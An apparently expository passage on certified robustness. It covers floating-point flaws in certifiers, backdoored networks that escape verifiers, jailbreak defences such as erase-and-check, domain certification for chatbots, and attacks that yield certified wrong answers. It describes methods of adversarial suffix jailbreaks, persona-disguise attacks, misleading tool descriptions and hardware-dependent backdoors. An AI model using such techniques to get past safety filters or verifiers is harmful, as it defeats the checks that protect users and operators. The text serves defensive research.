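*Rounded interval arithmetic* is sound because it tracks the error in each calculation. The program stores every number as an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, and reports the lower end of the final radius's interval. The attacks on random linear classifiers never succeeded against radii computed this way.

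### A certifier with verified code

Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier addresses both faulty code and rounding in the certifier. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. Here, the specification requires the certifier to be sound. The proof covers the code itself, so Dafny would have rejected a program with the bug that certified ties.

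The program stores numbers as exact fractions, so it never rounds by accident. Repeated multiplication would make these fractions very long, so after each step of Gram iteration the program rescales the matrix, cuts its entries to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the discarded part to the result.

Most square roots are not fractions, so the program approximates them with Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with the average of r and x/r. If the first estimate is too high, later ones never fall below the true root. Starting from 2, the estimates of √2 are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.414216. The true value is about 1.414214.

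This care makes the preparation slow. The program took 17 minutes to compute the bounds for the digit network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, although each live check takes only milliseconds. On a toy network with tiny weights, it computed a margin bound of about 7 × 10⁻¹², when the true rate was about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. That bound is far too high, but it is safe because it is above the true rate. The GloRo program had computed 0, which is below it.

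The proof leaves several things out:

- It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without *biases*, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's input. Tobler and colleagues expect biases to be easy to add.
- It assumes some standard mathematical facts without proving them, such as the fact that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm.
- It starts from the scores and weights that the program receives. If another part of the system supplies the wrong ones, the certificate describes a different computation.
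- It assumes that the network computes its scores in exact arithmetic, although real networks use floating point.

### Rounding in the network

Ignoring rounding in the network's own arithmetic allows false certificates even when the certifier makes no errors. Rounding can change the network's scores by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are, so no Lipschitz constant can describe the network as it actually runs. The Lipschitz check usually overestimates how fast the scores change, which might leave enough slack to cover the rounding.

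Murray tested this on the three networks from the Dafny study and found 30 counterexamples for each. The verified certifier passed each input, but the running network gave a nearby input a different label. With 32-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to matter in practice. With 16-bit arithmetic, they were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii a developer would use, such as 0.3 for digits, a search among ordinary images found no counterexamples on the 32-bit networks.

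An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added large constants to each network that cancel out in exact arithmetic but, in floating point, leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered digit network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier passed 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray's search found counterexamples for 24 of those certified images. It found counterexamples for 204 certified images on the clothing network and 370 on the CIFAR-10 network, where they made up 7.9% of the certified images. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

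The certifier can't detect this tampering because the added constants don't affect the margin bounds and barely change the scores. As with the small-weights bug, the risk comes mainly from networks that someone else supplied.

### The same network on different hardware

Floating-point results also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 gives 1. Software libraries add numbers in different orders depending on the processor and on how many inputs they handle at once, so the same weights can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

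Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds hold for the network in exact arithmetic, and *practically sound* if they hold for every result the deployed network can produce. They showed that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness by modifying a digit classifier. They added neurons that react to the order or precision of the arithmetic, which have no effect in some environments but make the network give wrong answers in others.

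The table shows the accuracy of one such network in two machine-learning libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on a CPU and a GPU.

| Images processed together | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

A developer who tested this network with PyTorch on a GPU, ten images at a time, would measure 98.11% accuracy. If a car ran the network with the same library and processor but one image at a time, the network would misclassify almost every image.

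Szász and colleagues ran eight well-known verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration detected the backdoor in the table, which they had designed to be easy to catch. Every configuration also wrongly certified images on two other networks, one with a backdoor triggered by a precision different from the verifier's and one with a backdoor triggered by rare orders of addition. Those orders did not occur in any of the eight environments they tested, so that network exposed a gap in the verifiers but was not a working attack.

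Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that is sound in practice, and they suspect that finding the worst order of addition is computationally intractable. The problem is easier if the deployed system always uses one known order. Bound propagation is then sound if it follows the same order and accounts for the same precision and rounding rules.

### A check that allows for rounding

Murray takes a different approach and adds a bound on the network's rounding error to the Lipschitz check. Suppose label j has the highest computed score, and consider its lead over another label i. The new check requires

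computed lead − εLᵢⱼ − E₀ − E_ε > 0,

where E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the received input, and E_ε bounds it at every input within ε.

The proof compares the computed lead at the received input x with the computed lead at any neighbour x′. The exact lead at x is at least the computed lead minus E₀. Moving to x′ reduces the exact lead by at most εLᵢⱼ. The computed lead at x′ is lower than the exact lead there by at most E_ε. If the computed lead at x is greater than E₀ + εLᵢⱼ + E_ε, j therefore keeps the higher score at x′ on the real machine.

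In the earlier sign example, "stop" leads by 1.5 and εLᵢⱼ is 1.25. If each error bound is 0.05, the remaining lead is 0.15 and the image passes. If each is 0.15, the remaining lead is −0.05 and the system abstains.

Murray computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer adds its own rounding error and can amplify the error from the previous layer. The program also confirms that no number can become too large for the format.

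This check rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and it certified nothing on the tampered networks at their usual radii. It also raises the abstention rate, most of all on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger increase there to the images, whose norms are large compared with the radius, which makes rounding errors larger relative to the protection required. Network size does not explain the difference, because a handwriting network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 percentage points of its certified share.

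Precision also greatly affects how many inputs the check certifies. In 64-bit arithmetic, it certified exactly the same inputs as the version without rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic it certified none, so it is unusable in systems that use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory.

Murray also removed most of the preparation time with a new program that runs Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. The program computed the CIFAR-10 norms in 19.5 seconds, and they matched the exact-fraction results to within a few parts in 100 billion.

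Murray found only one other public tool with a comparable guarantee for networks of this size: ERAN, which uses bound propagation. On four of five image networks, ERAN's 32-bit mode reached a VRA of at most 0.02%, while Murray's check reached between 27.5% and 79.1%. ERAN's task was also easier, because it checked a smaller region around each image. ERAN's rounding allowances build up with every multiplication in the analysis, while Murray's grow only with the layer norms.

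Murray's error bound holds for any order of addition within a neuron's sum, so it should also cover the variation that Szász and colleagues exploited, provided the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has confirmed the theory for one fixed order.

The certifier Murray ran is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines. It has no such proof, but Murray tested it against the Dafny certifier's results. The machine-checked theory also excludes software that replaces extremely small numbers with zero, as TensorFlow does in 32-bit arithmetic, although Murray extends the theory to this case on paper. The theory does not cover processors that merge several operations into one, or specialised AI chips with their own number formats.

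Other researchers try to verify the running software more directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into plain C code and applies general-purpose program verifiers, which can model the exact behaviour of floating-point numbers. It concludes that this is possible in principle but that current tools can't handle the scale. According to Murray, the largest network in the paper's benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, and the verifiers solve few of the problems.

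*TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, another proof-checking system, to give a network one formal definition that covers both running it and checking its certificates. The definition specifies the number format, so a proof can't rest on an unstated assumption of exact arithmetic. But the framework does not verify the code of the fast external routines that do the heavy computation, so a certificate for a network that uses them still depends on their correctness.

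## Does the approach extend to language models?

The approach extends only partly to language models. Researchers can certify that a filter will still flag a harmful prompt after an attacker adds words to it, or that a chatbot is very unlikely to give a particular off-topic answer. But no check for transformers, the networks behind these models, is as fast and general as the Lipschitz check for images.

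Text has no brightness values to adjust, so certifiers measure changes to it by counting edits. The *Levenshtein distance* between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The edits can be to characters or to *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. An attack on a language model also doesn't have to be subtle, since a user who wants forbidden instructions can add a string of gibberish longer than the request itself.

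"The same answer" needs a new definition too, because two good answers can differ in wording. If every distinct text counted as its own class, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers into a few groups instead. The groups can be harmful and harmless answers, the commands a robot can carry out, or answers that a second model judges to have the same meaning.

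### Certifying a number of edits

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) adapted the Lipschitz check to text classifiers. Their bound G limits how much one character edit can shrink the top label's lead, so dividing the lead by G and rounding down gives the number of edits the classifier can withstand. With a lead of 2.6 and G = 1.2, the check certifies two edits.

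As with images, G is a product with one factor per layer. The first layer turns each character into a vector. An edit adds a vector, removes one or swaps one for another, so this layer's factor is the length of the longest vector or difference between two vectors. The next layers are convolutions, which combine neighbouring characters, so one edit affects several positions. Each convolution's factor is the sum of the norms of its weights for the positions it combines.

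On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, this check reached a VRA of 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. It needs one run of the network and was about 10,000 times faster than existing methods. The protection is slight, since even swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits. The method also works only for convolutional networks, while nearly all large language models are transformers.

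### Why attention defeats the Lipschitz check

A transformer represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the text, using weights that depend on products of those vectors. Changing one token therefore changes both the values in the average and their weights. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the output of standard attention can change arbitrarily fast, so no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

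For example, suppose three tokens have the values 0, s and −s, and we average these values, weighting each in proportion to e raised to the product of that value and the first token's value. Because the first value is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. With s = 10, raising the first value to 0.01 moves the average to about 0.67, which is 67 times the change in the first value. With s = 100, raising the first value to 0.001 moves the average to about 6.7, or 6,700 times the change. This ratio grows without limit as s increases.

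A real model's finite vocabulary limits its input values, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant depends on the range of those values, however, and may be far too large to certify anything. Kim and colleagues propose another form of attention that computes its weights from distances between vectors and has a finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. But their ℓ2 bound on that constant grows slightly faster than the square root of the text's length.

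In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text, with and without an enforced Lipschitz bound. The ordinary network was right 39.4% of the time, compared with 21.2% for one with a bound below 10. To match the ordinary network's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴, at which a lead of 10 would give a certified radius of around 10⁻²⁶³.

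The true rate of change may be far lower than that bound. On one large batch of text, the largest value inside the constrained network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. But as with image networks, such a measurement is not a valid upper bound. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, published in October 2026, no transformer is known to have been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

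### Erasing tokens from a prompt

Certifying a separate filter avoids analysing the language model. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents *erase-and-check*, which is designed to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An automated search had found 20-token strings that made GPT-3.5 comply with up to 84% of the harmful requests they were added to.

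Erase-and-check uses a filter that labels text as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the received prompt and on versions with up to d tokens erased, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

Suppose an attacker adds two nonsense words to a five-word request and sends "explain how to forge passports zx qv". If each word counts as one token and d = 2, the procedure checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without "qv", then the prompt without "zx qv", which is the original request. If the filter flags the original request, the procedure flags the attack, whichever two words the attacker added. The procedure removes tokens because the attacker in this setting can only add them.

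The procedure therefore detects harmful prompts under attack at least as often as the filter detects the same prompts without an attack. This let Kumar and colleagues certify a lower bound on the detection rate without running any attacks. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the bound was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts. That second test is small, and a filter that misses 2% of harmful prompts would still have about a 9% chance of catching all 120.

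The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the added tokens all come at the end, d + 1 checks are enough. If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, the procedure has to try every block of up to d tokens. If the attacker can scatter them, it has to try every combination of up to d tokens.

| Tokens in received prompt | Maximum erased (d) | Checks, tokens at the end | Checks, one block anywhere | Checks, scattered tokens |
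|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 29 |
| 20 | 2 | 3 | 40 | 211 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 | 106 | 60,460 |
| 100 | 6 | 7 | 586 | 1.27 billion |
| 100 | 20 | 21 | 1,811 | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues timed the DistilBERT version on safe prompts averaging 14 tokens. Checking a prompt for an inserted block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds. Checking for inserted tokens scattered through the prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two, 4.59 for up to four and 28.11 for up to six, so protection against more than a few is impractical even for one-sentence prompts. Checking only a random 30% of the copies of the prompt with tokens erased took under 0.03 seconds and caught over 90% of the suffixes from one attack algorithm, but it gives no guarantee.

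### What the erasure certificate leaves out

The certificate does not cover how often the system refuses harmless prompts. Each extra check gives the filter another chance to make a mistake, so a larger d tends to cause more false refusals. In tests on unaltered safe prompts, the Llama 2 version correctly passed 97% and the DistilBERT version 98% when the system erased up to 20 tokens from the end.

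Kumar and colleagues see little need to certify safe prompts because users have no reason to get their own requests refused, but other people may have a reason to block them. For example, if an assistant summarizes a user's email, an attacker can send the user a message containing a harmful request, and the filter may block the whole summary. This has the same effect as a degradation attack on an image classifier.

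Flagging a prompt when any one version is flagged also lets the guarantee cover suffixes of up to d tokens. A majority vote, as used in smoothing, could not guarantee catching a suffix longer than half of d, because most of the versions might still contain part of it. One flag is enough because the certificate only has to prevent one kind of error, passing a harmful prompt.

The guarantee also requires the prompt to contain the original harmful request word for word. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested attacks that disguise a request by giving the model a persona. Erasing up to half the prompt, 198 tokens on average, made no difference, because the harmful content was spread across the prompt.

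*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing to certify language models against synonym swaps. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, runs the model on randomly altered copies of a prompt. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak stops working once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the jailbreak probably stops working. Either assumption can fail, because an attacker can look for a jailbreak that survives the alterations.

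### Keeping answers within a domain

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify the output instead of the prompt. Their method, VALID, is for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. It uses a small *guide model*, trained only on text from the permitted domain, to check whether an answer belongs to that domain.

Let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives answer y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the guide model produces y without seeing the prompt. The developer chooses a strictness setting k and a maximum number of drafts T.

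1. The main model drafts an answer y that is N tokens long.
2. The system releases y if L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y).
3. Otherwise the main model tries again, and the system abstains after T rejected drafts.

For every prompt x, the probability that the system outputs y is then at most

T · 2^(kN) · G(y).

If a prompt makes y more likely than 2^(kN) · G(y), the system always rejects y. Otherwise, each draft is y with probability at most 2^(kN) · G(y), and there are at most T drafts, so the system outputs y with probability at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This bound does not depend on the prompt, so the certificate covers all prompts, not just those within some radius of an original prompt.

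Suppose a medical chatbot uses k = 2 and T = 1, and the main model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. If the answer is medical and the guide gives each token 0.05, the ratio of the main model's probability to the guide's is 2 per token, which is below the limit of 2² = 4, so the system releases the answer. If the answer is about tax fraud and the guide gives each token 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the system rejects it. For any prompt, the probability that the system gives that tax answer is at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

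Emde and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B and a 184-million-parameter guide trained on medical questions and answers. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the off-topic answers. They could certify that the system would produce each off-topic answer in their test set with a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, while rejecting 15% of medical answers. Llama-3-8B scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they counted only correct answers that the system would release, the score fell to 66.7% with a bound of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰.

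The bound applies to each answer separately, and there are far too many off-topic answers to add up their probabilities. Emde and colleagues suggest that a service with ten requests a second could use a bound of about 10⁻⁹ to keep forbidden answers to one a year. With that bound, a single forbidden answer would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, but a list of 1,000 could appear up to about 315 times in total. The real number may be much lower, but the certificate does not show that, and it covers only the answers the developer tested.

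The guide model also cannot judge whether an answer suits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when asked how often to shower. The guide accepts this because it is a normal answer about tax returns. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from its opposite, so a medical chatbot could still give dangerous medical advice.

### Conformal abstention

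*Conformal abstention* controls how often the system gives wrong answers but doesn't check whether an attacker could change an answer. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) ask the model the same question several times and count how many of its answers agree in meaning. The system abstains if the count is below a threshold.

They set the threshold using n calibration questions with known answers. If the system would release W wrong answers to these questions, they choose the lowest threshold for which

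(W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the error rate they will accept. With 99 questions and α = 5%, the system may release at most four wrong answers. If a new question comes from the same source, it is equally likely to be any one of the 100 questions, and the extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system gets it wrong. The chance of releasing a wrong answer to the new question is then at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets and questions.

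This error rate is measured over all questions, including those on which the system abstains. If it abstains on half of them, up to 10% of the answers it releases could be wrong. The guarantee holds even when the model repeats the same wrong answer every time to some questions, because such errors also appear in the calibration data and raise the threshold.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how often a system has to abstain to meet a limit on errors among its released answers. If the model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the limit is α, the system must abstain on at least

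(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them. Even a perfect score, which withholds only wrong answers, cannot do better. When asked to find names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so a 10% limit requires abstaining on at least 15.6% of inputs. For a model with three billion parameters and a 42% error rate, the minimum is 35.6%.

Conformal abstention needs no access to the model's weights and works for models of any size, but its guarantee no longer holds when the inputs stop resembling the calibration data. For example, an attacker who finds one question that the model answers confidently but wrongly can ask it repeatedly. Kotte calibrated systems on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the allowed limit. The released answers exceeded that limit in 14 of 16 cases. A monitor that received the correct answer to every question certified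 none of the 16, but a deployed system rarely gets such complete feedback.

Other language models can cause the same failure. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied systems in which several models discuss a question and return a set of possible answers. Calibration without influence from the other models guaranteed that the set would contain the right answer 90% of the time. The rate fell to 74% when all the other models asserted a wrong answer. By contrast, *Conf-Guard* (2026), a jailbreak detector calibrated on ten attack strategies, broke its guarantee only occasionally on three new ones.

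### Images and agents

When a model takes an image along with the text, developers can use ordinary smoothing on the image. Seferis and colleagues add noise to the image, keep the text fixed and have a second model judge whether each answer is harmful. If most answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a radius within which no change to the image can alter that majority. They report that the method works with 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual, with little loss, which matters because each sample requires a full answer from a large model. The certificate does not cover changes to the text.

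The proof allows the judge to make mistakes, but assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. Suppose 40% of the answers are harmless, and the judge passes all of those plus a fifth of the harmful ones. It would then label 52% as harmless, and with enough samples the system could certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist. A developer can avoid this assumption by claiming only that the judge's majority verdict will stay the same.

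The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that certification suits single components such as image encoders. Certifying the whole process, from combining image and text to writing an answer, remains difficult.

Work on agents, which use a language model to choose and run software tools, is at an early stage. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies agents' tool calls against tampering with the training data, but not with the prompt. *CAGE* (2026) describes another method, ToolCert, which calculates a lower bound on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker can write misleading tool descriptions. That bound applies to a rate, but an operator deciding whether to let an agent make a particular bank transfer would need a guarantee for that one call.

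## Which claims about a deployed system does this support?

A passed check supports the claims that no change of size up to ε altered the deployed system's answer and that any two answered inputs within 2ε of each other get the same answer. Claims about correctness, tampering or safety need other evidence, however good the certifier is.

| Claim | Does it follow? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No change within ε altered this answer | Yes | A sound certifier for the network as it runs |
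| No two answered inputs within 2ε disagree | Yes | The same, and a single fixed model |
| The answer is correct | No | Labelled data, which give only a rate |
| Nobody manipulated the input | No | Separate evidence of where the input came from |
| Accuracy under attack is at least the measured VRA | Only for a model that always answers | Stable true labels and an allowance for sampling error |
| The guarantee survives a shift in the data | For single answers, but not for rates | New labelled data for the rates |
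| The whole system is safe | No | An argument that covers errors, fallback and timing |

### No change within ε, and no conflicts within 2ε

The first claim compares the certified answer with the bare model's answer to the original input. It covers the numbers that enter the network, which may differ from the camera's output. If the software doubles an image's contrast before classifying it, it also doubles any change to the image. A check at ε = 0.1 then covers changes of only up to 0.05 to the photograph. The operator should therefore state where in the processing ε applies.

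The second claim holds for one version of one model. If some cars in a fleet run last year's network and others run this year's, two cars can give conflicting certified answers to the same sign, for the same reason that a cascade of certified models can. If the certificates come from random sampling, both claims also have a small probability of error.

### Certified wrong answers

A certified answer can be wrong even without an attack. On the HIGGS physics data, almost a quarter of the certified answers were wrong. An attacker who makes changes larger than ε can deliberately produce wrong answers that are still certified.

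*Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) does this with a method called the *Shadow Attack*. An ordinary attack searches for a damaging change within a fixed norm bound. The Shadow Attack lets the norm grow and instead penalizes what people tend to notice: abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, shifts in overall colour, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. The resulting changes are mostly smooth patterns of lighter and darker areas.

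To get a certificate from randomised smoothing, the attacker's wrong label also has to win the vote among noisy copies of the input. The attack therefore adjusts its change to the input until a chosen wrong label does well on average over 400 noisy copies. It tries every wrong label and keeps the best result, except on ImageNet, where the researchers tried only ten labels to save time.

Among images that the smoothed classifier answered, the attack always found a misclassified version when it could change the three colour channels separately. It succeeded on 98.5% of these images when it had to change the channels equally. The table compares the average certified radius of the unaltered images with that of the attacked versions.

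| Data | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers to attack images had larger certified radii than the answers to unaltered images at every noise level. With σ = 0.5 and a required radius of 0.5, the average attack image would pass while the average unaltered image would fail. An operator therefore can't treat a large radius as a sign that an answer is right. The paper describes the attack images' radii as larger in general, but on ImageNet they were larger only at the lowest noise level, and only very slightly.

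Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks trained for certification with bound propagation at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. These networks gave correct, certified answers on about 28% of unaltered images and wrong, certified answers on about 33% of attack images.

These certificates were all true, as Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge. If an original image has certified radius r₀ and an altered one has certified radius r and a different label, the two certified balls can't overlap, so the attacker must have changed the image by more than r₀ + r. The attack works because people can overlook changes of that size.

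Later work made the changes much smaller. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) describes GhostCert, an attack that changes only the parts of a picture that most influence the classifier, following the outlines of the objects in it. In one example, the original ImageNet image had a certified radius of 0.40. The Shadow Attack needed a change of size 13.28 to get a wrong label certified at a radius of 1.14, while GhostCert got a wrong label certified at 1.23 with a change of size 4.

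A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, or 150,528 values. A change of size 4, spread evenly over all of them, alters each value by less than three brightness steps out of 255, and a change of size 1.23 alters each by less than one. A change can therefore be several times larger than the certified radius and still be hard to see.

Vo and colleagues attacked 100 correctly classified and certified images per setting, with full access to the network. Against an ensemble of three smoothed networks with σ = 0.25, GhostCert produced a wrong label for almost every image, while the Shadow Attack did so for about 40%. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on over 80% of images and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure, a smoothed classifier that first cleans each noisy copy with a diffusion model, GhostCert succeeded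 on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the allowed change. When the allowed change was too small to get the chosen label certified, GhostCert often forced an abstention instead. With an allowed change of size 2 and σ = 0.5, it did so on 84% of images for a single smoothed network.

These results also do not support the claim that nobody manipulated the input. An input that passes may be unchanged, changed by at most ε without affecting the answer, or changed by more than ε, and the check cannot distinguish between these cases. Lorenz and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that a certificate issued at inference time can guarantee "that the input was not manipulated by an attacker". An operator who needs that guarantee has to get it another way, for example from a camera that cryptographically signs its images.

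### Attacks that use the certified radius

An attacker can also use a certified radius to decide where not to look for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues use this in a two-stage attack in *Et Tu Certifications*.

1. While the label is still the original one, each step is slightly longer than the certified radius at the current point. Nothing closer can have a different label, so shorter steps would waste time.
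2. Once the label changes, the attack moves back towards the original. Each step stays inside the certified radius of the wrong label, so the label stays wrong while the total change shrinks.

In the redness example, suppose the attacker has lowered a stop sign's redness from 0.70 to 0.40, where the system answers "other" with a certified radius of 0.06. The attacker can raise the redness back to 0.45 without testing any value in between, because the certificate guarantees that all those values get "other".

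The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Each network used randomised smoothing with σ = 0.5.

| Data | Attack | Success rate | Median size of change | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Using radii | 90% | 2.02 | 0.34 s |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 2.04 s |
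| CIFAR-10 | Using radii | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Using radii | 63% | 1.14 | 4.49 s |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 51.46 s |

Using the radii made the attack four to eleven times faster and reduced the median change by 7% on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. The much larger reduction on ImageNet may partly reflect easier images, because the median covers only successful attacks and this attack succeeded on fewer images. Relative to each image's own certified radius, the typical successful change on ImageNet was 127% above the radius, compared with 211% for PGD.

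Cullen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the wrong label has any certified radius above zero. A system that requires a fixed radius ε would abstain on many of these inputs, because the attacker shrinks the change to each input, which moves it close to the decision boundary. To get a certified wrong answer from this system, the attacker would have to stop shrinking the change when the radius fell to ε.

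### Should the radii stay secret?

Cullen and colleagues recommend that operators keep the radii confidential, along with anything an attacker could use to calculate them. With randomised smoothing, anyone who knows σ can calculate the radius from the share of votes for each label, and with the Lipschitz check, anyone who knows the margin bounds can calculate it from the scores. The system should therefore return only the label or an abstention.

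Keeping the radii secret makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. Cullen and colleagues found that their attack still outperformed the alternatives when the attacker had to estimate σ, and they note that a determined attacker could train a substitute network and attack that. They did not test how much protection secrecy gives. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate the radii directly.

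Even if the system returns only an answer or an abstention, an attacker can gradually alter an image until the system first abstains, which reveals a point where the certified radius is about ε. Limiting how many similar queries each user can send would slow this down.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because an auditor or another part of the system may have good reason to see the radius. Giving radii to trusted users and withholding them from the public seems a reasonable compromise. The first two claims hold even if the attacker knows every radius, since their proofs do not depend on secrecy.

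### Does certification amount to security?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification ends the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. Developers of uncertified defences measure accuracy against known attacks, and a stronger attack can later lower that figure. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, if they stay within the certified norm bound.

In the position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn of "security theater" and argue that this does not amount to security. They object that a system can certify both clean and attacked inputs, that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging certification schemes, and that users may read too much into the word "guaranteed". An attacker may also make a kind of change that the certificate does not cover.

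The two papers agree on the theorem but differ on how much it matters, which depends on the *threat model*, meaning what an attacker is assumed to be able to do. The table shows the ℓ2 size of some simple changes to a CIFAR-10 image and whether certificates at two common radii cover them.

| Change to a 32 × 32 colour image | ℓ2 size | Covered at 36/255 (0.14) | Covered at 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
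| One value changes by 36 brightness steps | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,296 of the 3,072 values change by one step | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Every value changes by one step | 0.22 | No | Yes |
| Every value changes by eight steps | 1.74 | No | No |
| A white 4 × 4 patch covers mid-grey pixels | 3.46 | No | No |

A certificate at 36/255 does not cover brightening the whole image by one step out of 255. On larger images, the same radius covers a smaller change per pixel, because the change adds up over more pixels.

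Mangal and colleagues accept that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers do not have to keep their changes within a norm bound, and also too strong, because it lets an attacker set every pixel exactly, which requires complete control of the input. They still defend robustness under this threat model as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, since a model that fails on invisible noise is unlikely to withstand anything worse.

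They also argue that the alternatives are harder to make rigorous. A developer could use a second network to judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Some larger changes do have exact descriptions. A rotation, for example, depends on a single angle, so a developer can certify every rotation up to a certain angle even though rotating an image changes most of its pixels.

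If an operator faces deliberate attackers, Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case. An attacker who can set every pixel rarely has a reason to stop at ε, and GhostCert shows that larger changes can still look natural. Mangal and colleagues are right about the narrower question of changes within ε under the stated norm, where no attack can succeed against a sound certificate and nobody has to search for a stronger one. This guarantee is more useful when something outside the model limits the changes. With a few physical sensors, for example, an engineer may know the largest error each can make and set ε to cover it.

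### Is accuracy under attack at least the VRA?

Mangal and colleagues prove the fifth claim for a model that always answers. Let F be the model and F* the true labelling. In the proof, the attacker changes one natural input x to x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε.

1. Suppose x counts towards VRA, so that F(x) = F*(x) and the certifier passes x.
2. Because the certifier is sound, F(x + δ) = F(x).
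3. By assumption, the true label does not change within ε of a natural input, so F*(x + δ) = F*(x).
4. Therefore F(x + δ) = F*(x + δ), and the model is right about the altered input.

Every input that counts towards VRA therefore also counts towards accuracy under attack. In the published theorem, VRA is strictly lower, but the proof allows the two to be equal.

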